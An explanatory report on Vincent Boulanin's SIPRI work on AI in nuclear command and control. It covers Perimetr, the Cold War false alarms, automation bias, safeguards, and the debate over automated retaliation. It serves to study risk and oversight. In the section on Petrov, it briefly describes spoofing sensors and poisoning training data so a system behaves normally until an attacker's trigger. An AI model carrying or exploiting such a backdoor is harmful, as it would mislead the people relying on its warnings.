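# Vincent Boulanin on keeping human decision-making in nuclear command and control

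## Boulanin's position and the automation already in nuclear forces

Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), holds that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. He also considers machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from data, too opaque and too hard to test for the most critical parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 comprises the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning of an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders to the forces. He still sees uses for artificial intelligence in detecting attacks, protecting networks and managing nuclear forces, and he stresses that computers have done some of this work since the 1960s.

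Boulanin earned a doctorate in political science in Paris and joined SIPRI in 2014. According to his staff profile, SIPRI's *Dr Vincent Boulanin*, he directs the institute's Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme and has briefed the UN Security Council on emerging technologies. In 2024 he became an expert to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an independent body that an international summit set up in 2023. Much of his work concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments discuss these weapons under a treaty on conventional arms. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a short essay for United Nations University, Boulanin (2018) complained that this leaves the talks with "a major blind spot" on nuclear weapons.

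### From the sensor to the launch order

A nuclear launch in response to an attack passes through four stages. In early warning, satellites and radars detect possible incoming missiles, and computers turn the signals into something an officer can read. Officers then assess whether the attack is real, for instance by checking the raw data from separate sensors. Whoever holds launch authority decides whether to launch. Finally, the command system transmits the order to missile crews, submarines and bombers.

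In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), an essay collection that Boulanin edited, the disarmament researcher John Borrie compares this arrangement to a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and early warning, and the other is everything that follows a decision, where there is little chance to reconsider because nobody can recall a missile after launch. Both weights are already highly automated. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which people still handle, as far as outsiders know. Borrie worries that software will spread through assessment and decision until it connects the two automated ends. He draws on Charles Perrow, Scott Sagan and Paul Bracken, who wrote about accidents in complex systems and in nuclear command and warned that hidden interactions between warning and the rest of the chain could end in catastrophe.

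### What the superpowers automated

Boulanin, Saalman and three SIPRI colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) that the United States and the Soviet Union each had to convince the other that it could absorb a first strike and still retaliate. To do so, they needed warning and command systems that could identify a threat and a suitable response within minutes to a few hours. From the 1960s, both sides therefore developed software to help plan the transmission of launch orders, the refuelling of bombers in flight, and the targeting and guidance of missiles. There was never really any dispute about automation after launch, when a ballistic missile guides itself to its target.

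States also automated early warning, largely because of launch on warning, a posture under which a state may retaliate once it detects an attack, before the missiles land. Such a state has to assess the attack, decide and transmit orders while the missiles are still in flight, whereas a state that plans to ride out the strike has more time to respond. Any minute a computer saves in processing radar data therefore gives leaders another minute to think. The original argument for automation was that it gave people more time to decide, and Boulanin now makes much the same argument for machine learning in early warning. But leaders who launch on warning act before any explosion has confirmed that the attack is real, so they depend heavily on the sensors and software being right.

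Cold War sensors and chips were crude and false alarms were numerous, the best known being the Soviet one of 1983, and policymakers in both the United States and the Soviet Union were reluctant to hand over assessment or launch decisions. They kept a human in the loop, meaning that a system could not complete an action until a person approved it. Boulanin and colleagues name two situations in which the superpowers considered more automation. One was an attack that left no time for a human response, for which missile defences generally had a pre-authorised mode. The other was a strike that wiped out the leadership before it could give any orders.

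All of this was rule-based automation, in which software follows instructions written by programmers. Anyone who knows the rules and the inputs can work out the output. Target recognition in air defence, an example from Boulanin's chapter in the 2019 collection, shows how machine learning differs. Air defence systems have recognised targets automatically since the 1970s. Traditionally, engineers load these systems with a library of target signatures, covering each target against every background and in all the weather they can think of. This is laborious, and progress has been slow. With deep learning, a branch of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, engineers could instead supply examples from which the software learns to distinguish an airliner from a strategic bomber.

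Boulanin expects the second kind to perform much better. But nobody has written down the distinction it uses, so an engineer has no rule to consult to find out how it will treat an aircraft unlike those in its training data. This leads to his central objection, in the same chapter, that nuclear command and control is "too safety-critical" to hand to software that its own builders and users only partly understand. He adds that states would have to solve hard problems of testing and verification before they could trust such systems with nuclear missions.

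Boulanin adds that ordinary rule-based software would be enough to automate command and control further than anyone has. A government that wanted a machine to order a launch would not have to wait for better AI, so the opacity of machine learning cannot be the only reason governments have held back. The case for human decision-making therefore needs an argument besides opacity, because some fully explainable systems should not make launch decisions either.

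In 2018 Boulanin wrote that "AI" had been part of nuclear deterrence for decades, while the 2020 report mostly describes the same systems as automation. Both usages are defensible because, as Boulanin and colleagues observe, people tend to stop calling a technology AI once it is in wide use. But the 1960s AI in these accounts was a program that followed written rules, so its record is weak evidence of how a trained model would behave in the same role.

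### Perimetr, the "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union took rule-based automation of command furthest. In 1985 it deployed Perimetr, which Western writers usually call the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike destroyed the leadership. Drawing on David Hoffman's history of the system, Boulanin and colleagues set out its logic as a conditional with three tests:

- the system is on;
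- a nuclear weapon has struck Soviet territory;
- the communications link to the General Staff's war room is dead.

If all three hold, the process of launching a retaliatory strike begins. If one of them fails, it doesn't.

The first test depends on someone having decided in advance to activate the system. The second distinguishes Perimetr from launch on warning, because the trigger is a detonation rather than a radar track. The third uses the communications link to infer whether the leaders are still alive, since no sensor can measure that directly. A working link counts as proof that they are alive, and the decision stays with them. A broken link counts as evidence that they are dead, although a communications failure with some other cause could produce the same input. The rule is transparent, but it can still give a wrong answer when an input is misleading.

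Boulanin's accounts differ on what the Dead Hand, or Perimetr, did once the conditions for activating it were met. In the 2018 essay he called it "fully-automated" and said the Soviet Union was the only country to have pursued such a system. In the 2020 report he and his co-authors call it "semi-automated", because it passed the authority to decide to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker deep underground, though elsewhere in the report they write "automated". The 2020 version is the better one to rely on because it explains the mechanism and cites a source for it. It also changes what Perimetr is a precedent for, since a system that passed the decision to a few officers could not start nuclear retaliation by itself, as the 2018 description implies.

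Even on the semi-automated reading, Perimetr keeps a human in the loop but provides little human control. A duty officer who knows only that a bomb has gone off and the line to Moscow is dead can still refuse to act, so there is a human in the loop. Human control also requires people to understand the situation well enough to make the decision themselves, and then to make it. Borrie allows that the Dead Hand might count as a kind of pre-delegation, in which leaders hand down their authority beforehand, but he also describes the human beings in it as "just cogs". He cites Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, who argued that American missile crews following preset launch instructions in a bunker are really part of an automated system.

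The system was reportedly also meant to have a calming effect, since assured retaliation would give an overeager Soviet leader less reason to launch early in a crisis. But Moscow kept Perimetr secret until the Cold War was over, so it could hardly have made Washington more careful, as Borrie notes. The United States declined to build an equivalent because it feared a malfunction would cause a nuclear catastrophe, though it did develop rockets that could broadcast pre-recorded launch orders if the usual communications failed. According to some reports, Russia has since upgraded Perimetr, but Boulanin and colleagues found it impossible to determine whether the upgrades involve any AI.

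### His statements in order, and who else is speaking

Boulanin alone wrote the December 2018 essay, which reads more as a forecast than a prohibition. He wrote that machine learning systems "operate like black boxes" and that nuclear-armed states were unlikely to adopt them quickly, because they would need to test and certify them first. He also cited the conservatism of the nuclear business, where the US military allegedly still used 8-inch floppy disks to coordinate its forces, though it reportedly replaced them in 2019. He expected some benefit from the technology too, since better information in time-critical situations could reduce the risk of miscalculation.

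His 2019 chapter, which he also wrote alone, is firmer and is the best single source for his own view of command and control. In it, he suggests that machine learning might improve early warning by sharpening sensors, searching large bodies of intelligence data and predicting an adversary's preparations. For command and control, it might defend against cyberattack and jamming or help planners manage their forces, while long-endurance drones could relay messages when satellites fail. The volume's executive summary pools the views of 14 experts. It lists a binding agreement on human control of launch decisions as a policy option, but that does not mean Boulanin argues for one in his chapter.

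The five authors of the 2020 report are Boulanin, Lora Saalman, Petr Topychkanov, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson. They drew on workshops in Europe, Asia and the United States, and they take sole responsibility for the contents, so attributing its claims to SIPRI is imprecise. But the passage on command and control follows Boulanin's 2019 chapter almost word for word, as noted in a footnote, so readers can safely credit him with that argument.

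In 2019 Boulanin saw a general agreement among nuclear-armed states that they should not automate command and control further. A year later he and his co-authors instead described an agreement among nuclear-weapon experts, who opposed putting machine learning and autonomy into command and control. The later claim is much weaker evidence of what governments will do. It is also easier to support, but they still noted an exception, since two American experts had called in August 2019 for a fully automated US system based on machine learning. Boulanin himself treated the adoption of these technologies somewhere in the nuclear enterprise as settled. "The key question is not if, but when, how and by whom," he said in SIPRI's press release for the report.

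In December 2022 he gave two interviews to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. *Vincent Boulanin on the Dangers of AI in Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2022) covered strategic stability, AI in nuclear command and control, and how AI could cause unintended nuclear escalation. *Vincent Boulanin on Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) followed a week later. It had almost ten minutes under the heading "A human should remain in the loop" and a segment on automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports without checking it. These topics are taken from the institute's headings, which are not quotations from him.

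OpenAI had released ChatGPT the day before the first interview appeared, so Boulanin's detailed written case predates the wide use of large language models. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, credits these models with heightening worries about AI in high-stakes decisions. In 2019 Boulanin emphasized the immaturity of the technology, an argument that better models could weaken. His objection to opacity is more likely to last, because even if a system were right nearly every time, its operators might still be unable to tell when it was wrong.

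His more recent publications are mostly about other subjects. SIPRI's list for 2025 and 2026 includes his work on the procurement of military AI and the dangers that civilian AI poses to peace. Nuclear launch does come up in a yearbook chapter, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in which Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) summarise UN Secretary-General António Guterres's appeal to nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would decide on nuclear use.

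Others at SIPRI have continued the nuclear work. Vladislav Chernavskikh wrote SIPRI (2024), a paper on AI in early warning and nuclear command that cites the 2020 report. He then co-wrote SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) with Su, Saalman and Wilfred Wan; Boulanin commented on drafts but is not an author. SIPRI (2026), a survey of China, India and the United States, relies on technical, media and industry reports because official positions remain unclear.

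The most widely repeated line also came not from Boulanin but from Dan Smith, then SIPRI's director. In June 2025 news outlets carried his "doomsday" warning about giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and Mukherjee (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons?*, presented it as SIPRI's. Boulanin would presumably agree with the substance, but his own writing on the subject is much less dramatic.

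## How automation could lead to nuclear use by mistake

AI could help with early warning, and the danger Boulanin describes begins there. Boulanin and colleagues imagine a surveillance drone that processes its own data and picks out both objects and situations, such as an unusual movement of troops or weapons. An underwater vehicle could keep watch for months. Messmer adds that leaders could use any extra warning time to calm a crisis.

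### Why faster systems can leave less time

Boulanin and his co-authors also argue that commanders adopt faster sensors and software to gain time, but these systems speed up the fighting and take that time away. Commanders then need still more automation in early warning and command, which leaves people less and less chance to notice a mistake. This increases the risk of accidental escalation, in which a conflict crosses the nuclear threshold because of an action nobody planned.

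They offer no figures, and the paradox fits some cases better than others. A ballistic missile's flight time doesn't depend on the software that detects it, so faster processing does leave more time to decide. But a state can lose far more time than it gained when its adversary changes weapons. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and predicts that hypersonic glide vehicles will cut it to less than ten. The window shrinks because AI-enabled navigation and control let these weapons manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later, not because they fly much faster than intercontinental missiles.

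In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue that AI used only in conventional war can still raise the nuclear risk, because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander system fires missiles with either kind of warhead. If a state used AI to mount a cyberattack on a satellite that serves both purposes, the victim might respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Decision-support software that sped up both sides' reactions would leave officers less time to find out what the attacker intended.

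### Three ways in which supervision fails

The usual safeguard against an unreliable machine is to have a person check it, and Boulanin and colleagues describe three ways that person can fail.

One risk is automation bias, in which an operator who has watched a system give the right answer for years stops checking it. The better the system, the more sensible not checking seems. Lack of time also keeps operators from checking. Messmer mentions Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, which reportedly has a high error rate and whose operators reportedly had too little time to verify its recommendations.

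An operator can also trust a system too little, and ignore or override correct information because of a mistaken assumption. On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft climbing, but crew members believed it was diving towards them.

The remaining failure is the "out-of-the-loop control problem". Because automation does the routine work, the operator has only a vague picture of events when something goes wrong and cannot form a clear one in time. Boulanin and colleagues attribute two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which US Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft, to this problem. The Patriot had human operators in the loop, as Messmer points out, but they lacked the understanding they needed to use their authority well, so having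 a human in the loop did not ensure human control.

It is hard to prevent all of these failures at once. Officers who learn to doubt a warning system are less prone to automation bias, but they are also more likely to override it when it is right. Doubt is also not always the more peaceful choice, since the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to believe their computer.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

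On 9 November 1979 computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet strike under way because a software simulation of an attack had somehow got into the live warning display. Senior officers convened a threat-assessment conference, the intercontinental missile force received a preliminary warning, and the entire North American interceptor force went on alert. The officers then checked the raw data from satellites and radars around the country, found no sign of an attack and cancelled the alert.

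On 3 June 1980 the failure of a single computer chip caused American systems to report a Soviet strike again, but the number of missiles kept changing. Commanders put missile and bomber crews on alert while officers conferred, and once more the raw data showed that the alarm was false.

The Soviet case occurred at about half past midnight on 26 September 1983, when the early-warning system Oko signalled that five missiles were on their way from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was supervising the system, cross-checked the information with his team but could not establish whether the alarm was real. He still reported it as false, because he knew the system's technical limits and reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Messmer attributes the false alarm to unusual sunbeams passing through clouds, and adds that Petrov received an official reprimand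 for not following protocol.

Officers caught these false alarms in different ways. In 1979 the display showed a convincing attack, but the raw data refuted it. In 1983 the cross-check was inconclusive, but the attack on the screen made little sense. Neither check would have caught a false alarm that looked like a real attack and that officers could not rule out from other data. American forces also went on alert in 1979 before anyone had finished checking, and a worried adversary could have noticed.

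### Petrov's decision with machine learning

At SIPRI's workshops in Stockholm and New York, participants discussed a modern version of the 1983 case. In this scenario, an early-warning system that uses machine learning wrongly reports an attack, and commanders have minutes to decide whether to launch. Participants disagreed about how likely this was to end in nuclear use.

Some worried about automation bias, because a system that detects missiles better than today's hand-written software will look safer, and the officer on duty may see no need to verify its reports. Petrov had a new and relatively untested system, but a future officer might have one with an excellent record. A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert have learned to cross-check several systems before acting. Others doubted that every state would have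 the money or the will to do so, and North Korea came up repeatedly. But North Korea, India and Pakistan reportedly had no early-warning systems at the time, so a Petrov incident there seemed unlikely outside a deep crisis or a war.

The out-of-the-loop problem would arise when the officer tried to investigate. As software does more of the sorting and comparing, officers find it harder to tell a real attack from a fault, or a fault from sabotage. Too little trust in the software could also do damage. A nervous officer might overrule software that had correctly identified a launch as a satellite rocket, much as the Vincennes crew misjudged the airliner, and so cause the kind of false alarm that human checks are meant to prevent.

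Machine learning also makes Petrov's own reasoning harder to repeat. He could weigh the alarm against what he knew of the system's limits. With an opaque system, nobody can give the operators a full list of limits. Such a system may also report high confidence even when it is wrong. Boulanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which image-recognition software reported more than 99 per cent confidence that it had found familiar objects in pictures that no human could recognise. In another, the software completely mislabelled an image after researchers made changes too small for people to see. An officer who saw a score of 99 per cent on a warning screen would therefore learn how strongly the signal matched patterns the software had learned, but much less about whether missiles were coming.

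An adversary can exploit the same weakness by feeding false signals to a sensor (spoofing) or by corrupting the data that a system learns from or analyses (poisoning). A poisoned system might behave normally until it receives the signal the attacker chose.

Nobody has carried out a nuclear attack since 1945, so, as a Russian expert told the workshops, there is no record from which software could learn to predict one. Programmers would have to rely on wargames, and they could easily build their own country's assumptions about the enemy into the model. Detecting an attack is less affected by this problem, because missile tests and space launches provide real examples of launches. Even so, Messmer warns that data from peacetime or other kinds of crisis could lead a system to misread signals in a nuclear crisis. Workshop participants doubted that any state would strike first on a prediction alone.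 They expected leaders to look for confirmation and perhaps wait for tangible evidence, such as a detected launch, in which case the decision would again depend on the early-warning system.

### Fear of a rival's AI

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war before any state has installed it. In 2018 Boulanin wrote that even suspected adoption by one state might push others into destabilising measures, and the 2020 report examines these in turn. Outsiders can count missile silos but cannot measure software the same way, so a government may easily overestimate its rival's AI. If it believed the rival could soon destroy its means of retaliation, it might rush its own AI into service, build more nuclear weapons or drop a promise not to use them first. It might also put its forces on higher alert, or automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with Perimetr.

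A higher alert level would make false alarms more dangerous because it would leave less time to discover a mistake. In 2020 only Russia and the United States had deployed nuclear weapons that they could launch within minutes. China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom needed longer, though less than a day. Workshop participants thought fear of AI was unlikely to lead a state to raise its alert level unless its relations with other nuclear powers were already deteriorating badly.

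Boulanin and colleagues expected the latest advances in AI to take many years, if not decades, to become military capabilities. That forecast now looks wrong for conventional war. AI Frontiers describes American and Israeli forces using AI in the 2026 war with Iran to sort through potential targets for thousands of strikes. But the argument about fear never depended on the forecast, and a government that worries about its rival's AI can now study how AI is used in a real war.

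Misperception can also lead to inadvertent escalation, in which one side deliberately does something that the other unexpectedly takes as crossing a threshold. One workshop participant devised an example near Murmansk, a major Russian naval base:

1. Russian underwater sensors detect an unknown object, which could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo.
2. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert.
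3. American early-warning and surveillance systems detect the change, and the United States raises its own alert level.

The object is really a sensing vehicle belonging to a non-nuclear ally of the United States. The ally has lost control of it and has not told the United States, so US officials cannot explain it to Russia.

Each government in this scenario responds understandably to what it can see. But the scenario ends with two forces on alert, which is still some way from a launch. It also requires very little AI, since any underwater drone that had lost contact could have started it. Autonomy matters mainly because states will take more risks with vehicles that carry no crew. Boulanin and colleagues call the scenario a remote possibility. They mention that China seized an American underwater drone in December 2016 and returned it about a week later, without much harm to relations. An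 American participant argued that uncrewed vehicles would lead to more limited clashes without raising the risk of escalation, because losing one does so little political damage.

Someone outside the conflict could create the misunderstanding on purpose, for example by releasing fake recordings suggesting that the United States had put its nuclear forces on high alert. Workshop participants judged this possible but difficult, and Boulanin and colleagues thought intelligence services would eventually expose the fakes. A fake could still do harm before then. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

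### The objection that the danger is overstated

AI Frontiers considers the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons misplaced. It argues that no political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life, or follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. Authoritarian leaders would be even less willing, and in China one man has the authority to order a launch. A study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Armed forces also have little use for such a system, because AI helps them find moving targets repeatedly in a conventional campaign, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance.

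This is a good argument against the scenario in which a machine orders the launch, and Boulanin and colleagues also thought it unlikely that any major nuclear power would fully automate command and control. It also casts doubt on wargames in which language models play national leaders, such as a King's College London study in which the models used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. No government has given language models that role. The design of such games can also be a problem. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises one in which simulated accidents could only make a player's move more aggressive, and only after the game had reached nuclear levels.

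But AI Frontiers assumes that leaders form a judgement before they receive the machine's advice. A mistake in warning or intelligence affects them earlier, while they are still forming that judgement. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described an example in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN in September 2026. That spring, during the war with Iran, a report had circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler's summary (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, a Special Operations Command analyst had queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft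 were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off.

CNN based the story on four unnamed sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. Boarding a ship is also far short of nuclear war, although one source thought the episode "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the error occurred under direct human supervision. The commanders had acted on what looked like an ordinary intelligence report and had not knowingly deferred to a chatbot. Officials found the mistake by going back to the raw material, as their predecessors had in 1979.

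Better information would have prevented that mistake, but it may not prevent others. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that leaders can misjudge even accurate information. They emphasise psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. Their evidence comes from a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) presents in full. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troop deaths. Of those who read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the war, compared with 27.6 per cent of those who read that it would kill 2 million.

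The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for one strike or the other rose to 40 per cent. Most of that support went to the smaller strike, which looked moderate by comparison. The participants were ordinary citizens rather than leaders, and Slovic and Lin report no AI advice in the experiment, so it is only indirect evidence of how an AI adviser might affect a president. But it shows that a list of options can change a decision even when everything in it is true. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive such lists from an algorithm. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that an opaque recommendation can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

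AI Frontiers treats leaders' confidence in their own judgement as a protection, whereas McDermott (2026) counts overconfidence among the biases that make nuclear decisions dangerous, and considers authoritarian leaders freer than others to act on it. The two disagree less than it seems, because AI Frontiers also concludes that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of new weapons.

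Boulanin and colleagues find it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use. They think that political tension, poor communication and unclear signals of intent would matter at least as much. This makes a technical failure less worrying in peacetime, when officers have good reason to doubt that anyone would attack, than in a war between nuclear powers, when a false alarm would be harder to dismiss.

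## The safeguards he proposes and the objections to them

Boulanin's fullest list of safeguards is in the 2020 report, which he wrote with four co-authors. Boulanin and his colleagues take most of the list from past false alarms and friendly-fire incidents. They begin with equipment and procedures, which a state can change without asking anyone and change back just as easily.

### People between the warning and the launch

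Boulanin and colleagues want states to separate early-warning systems from the systems that launch nuclear weapons, and to make people the only link between them. This addresses Borrie's fear that software will connect these two automated systems. A false alarm can't become a launch order by itself if the warning computer isn't connected to the missiles.

Separation doesn't help if the false alarm convinces the person in the middle. Boulanin and his co-authors therefore add that people must make the final judgement about what the warning data mean, and that only people may authorise a launch. One workshop participant wanted to bar anyone who runs early warning from authorising the use of nuclear weapons.

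The Patriot incidents of 2003 show that a person with the final say can still get it wrong. Boulanin and colleagues propose several measures to make the supervisor better at the job:

- Engineers should test a new system hard enough to find its limits before it enters service, so that operators know when to distrust it.
- Designers should try out screens and controls on real users, measuring how well they understand the situation and monitoring their physical responses. The aim is to catch automation bias, excessive distrust and the out-of-the-loop problem during design.
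- Operators need more training as automation increases, even though commanders might expect to need less.
- Commanders should spread control along the chain of command, so that one person's mistake has to get past several others.

Boulanin and colleagues also advise states to keep machine learning out of the most critical parts of their nuclear forces, above all command and control, until it can be reliably tested. They want governments to fund research on testing and explainable AI, and if that research succeeded, the restriction would lapse. The requirement that a person authorise every launch does not depend on the results of such research. In 2025 SIPRI was still calling for safety standards and reliability testing, so lifting the restriction seems some way off.

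The rule is looser for early warning. Boulanin and colleagues warn against adopting machine learning for this purpose too soon, but they also explain how a state could use it with suitable cross-checks. The looser rule makes sense if a person actually reviews the warning before any launch, since that gives at least one more chance to catch an error.

### Why two warning systems may count as one

Boulanin and colleagues argue that no state should decide to launch on the basis of a single source of information. They want early-warning systems to use different types of sensor and different pattern-recognition algorithms whose results are checked against each other. Two algorithms that learn the same task, such as spotting an incoming missile, should learn it from different data. Trained analysts should then compare the result with human intelligence.

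The Russian expert who said that Petrov incidents happen all the time relied on this kind of redundancy to contain them. The other participants had doubts about states too poor or too insecure to match it.

Even a rich and careful state may get less from redundancy than it expects. Suppose, in an invented example, that a state has two warning systems and that each wrongly reports an attack in one of every 1,000 cases it examines. How often both are wrong together depends on whether their errors are related:

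- If the errors are independent, both systems err in 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 of cases, or one in a million.
- If shared training data makes the second system repeat the first one's error one time in five, both err in 1/1,000 × 1/5 of cases, or one in 5,000.

The related pair produces joint false alarms 200 times as often as the independent pair, although each system is as accurate as before. At ten cases a day, the independent pair would agree on a false attack about once in 270 years, and the related pair about once every 500 days. To detect the difference, engineers would have to run both systems on the same cases and count how often they fail together, because testing each system separately would not reveal it.

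Separate training data may be hard to find. With so few real examples, two teams could easily end up using the same missile tests and simulations.

Systems can also share a fault in the data they receive. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives the example of the American false alarm of 1979, which was caused by a training tape. A realistic training tape contains all the sensor data of a real attack, so an AI that combined those data would almost certainly have reported one. The officers avoided the error by checking raw data that the tape had not affected. A second algorithm reading the same corrupted feed would not have helped, however different its training. A second source therefore has to be separate all the way back to the sensor.

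Requiring agreement also makes a state more likely to miss a real attack. If each hypothetical system misses one real attack in 1,000, and the state acts only when both report one, it will miss almost twice as many attacks as it would with one system. A state that can absorb a strike and retaliate later can accept this much more easily than one that plans to launch on warning, so how much redundancy a state will tolerate depends partly on its nuclear posture.

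### No first use, lower alert levels and openness

Boulanin (2018) had already suggested in his United Nations University essay that new remedies might be unnecessary. The existing options he named were promises not to use nuclear weapons first, lower alert levels, and more openness about plans to modernise nuclear forces. The 2020 report examines all three.

Only China and India had a no-first-use policy in 2020. Boulanin and his colleagues thought universal adoption would be one of the most effective ways to prevent escalation, though some Russian and American workshop participants disagreed. Boulanin and his colleagues also thought universal adoption was highly unlikely. Allies in Europe and East Asia constrain the United States because they have their own views about its nuclear policy. Statements from China and India had also raised doubts about how long their promises would last.

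The authors may overrate a no-first-use pledge as a safeguard against false alarms. A government that launches because its computers wrongly report an attack believes it is retaliating, so even a sincere pledge wouldn't stop it. The pledge is more useful in a conventional crisis, where it gives the other side less reason to read an unexplained drone or troop movement as preparation for a nuclear strike.

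Lowering alert levels would deal with false alarms more directly. If Russia and the United States took their missiles off launch-ready status, their leaders would have more time to discover a mistake. Boulanin and colleagues would welcome this but caution that it still requires trained staff, sound data and good cybersecurity. They called it unrealistic at the time but hoped that Moscow and Washington might agree to it later.

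That hope now looks less realistic. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired, and that China is on course to expand its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035.

Openness is the easiest of the three safeguards because a state can begin alone. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that governments publish their military AI policies and name an official other countries can contact about them. Nuclear-armed states could explain how people control any AI in early warning, and announce exercises or seabed surveys that a rival might misread. They also propose joint work on identifying friendly underwater vehicles, which might have defused the imagined crisis near Murmansk. But outsiders can't check what a government tells them about its software,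 so openness reduces suspicion only among those who already trust that government.

### The case for automated retaliation

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American experts Lowther and McGiffin (2019) call for an automated US system because they think leaders will soon have too little time to respond to an attack. They argue that new weapons are shrinking the 15 to 30 minutes of warning that ballistic missiles give. They cite an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles could arrive with little warning and destroy parts of the command system before the president could use it.

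Under their proposal, the president would approve a set of responses in advance. AI would detect an incoming attack, select the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces to carry it out. They consider this far more than an automated dead man's switch like Perimetr, because the software would base its choice on its own assessment of the attack.

They hedge the proposal heavily. They write that the United States "may need" such a system, concede that AI has failed often, and observe that no program can learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as one learned the board game Go. They expect AI to relieve the time pressure only to a small degree. They also set out three alternatives:

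- build forces that can survive a first strike;
- strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent;
- place missiles close enough to adversaries to put them under the same time pressure, in the hope that they will negotiate.

Lowther and McGiffin quote a paragraph from Boulanin's 2018 essay in support, but none of the uses of machine learning he lists in it involves choosing a nuclear response.

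His work answers much of their case. Nobody could adequately test such a system or reverse its decision, and there is no record of real nuclear attacks from which it could learn. Approving the responses beforehand doesn't amount to human control, because the president would not know the situation in which the software would apply them. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, also rejected the idea of an American Dead Hand, less than a month after they published it.

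Boulanin's proposals do less to address the shortage of time. Cross-checking sensors, consulting analysts and spreading control along the chain of command all take minutes. A president with only six minutes may keep the formal authority to decide but have no chance to understand what is happening. Lowering alert levels would help, but he and his co-authors doubted that the United States would do so.

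Lin looks for a solution in the nuclear forces as well as the software. A state has to launch quickly only if it would otherwise lose its weapons or its ability to command them. Eliminating missiles in fixed silos would remove one reason to launch on warning, although Lin takes no position on whether the United States should eliminate them. Missile submarines can generally survive a first strike and retaliate later.

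More survivable forces, an option Lowther and McGiffin raise themselves, follow the same logic. They object that this option means accepting many American deaths in a first strike, the possible loss of the leadership and a radical change to a modernisation plan that would already cost $494 billion over a decade. The cost is a fair objection, but the deaths are a weaker one because automated retaliation wouldn't stop missiles already in flight. It would save those lives only by deterring the attack, which survivable forces are also meant to do.

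### Automation as a way to make threats believable

Schwartz and Horowitz raise a different problem: a government might automate its weapons to frighten people. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The prospect of retaliation won't stop a computer unless someone programs it to take that into account. A leader can therefore make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a machine, much as a driver in a game of chicken can by throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

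In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in surveys of two samples of the British public and 117 members of Parliament. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft there. In one version, Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected NATO's intervention.

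Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe an automated threat than one that was not. In the first survey, of 800 people, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. Members of Parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, but on average they didn't find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer.

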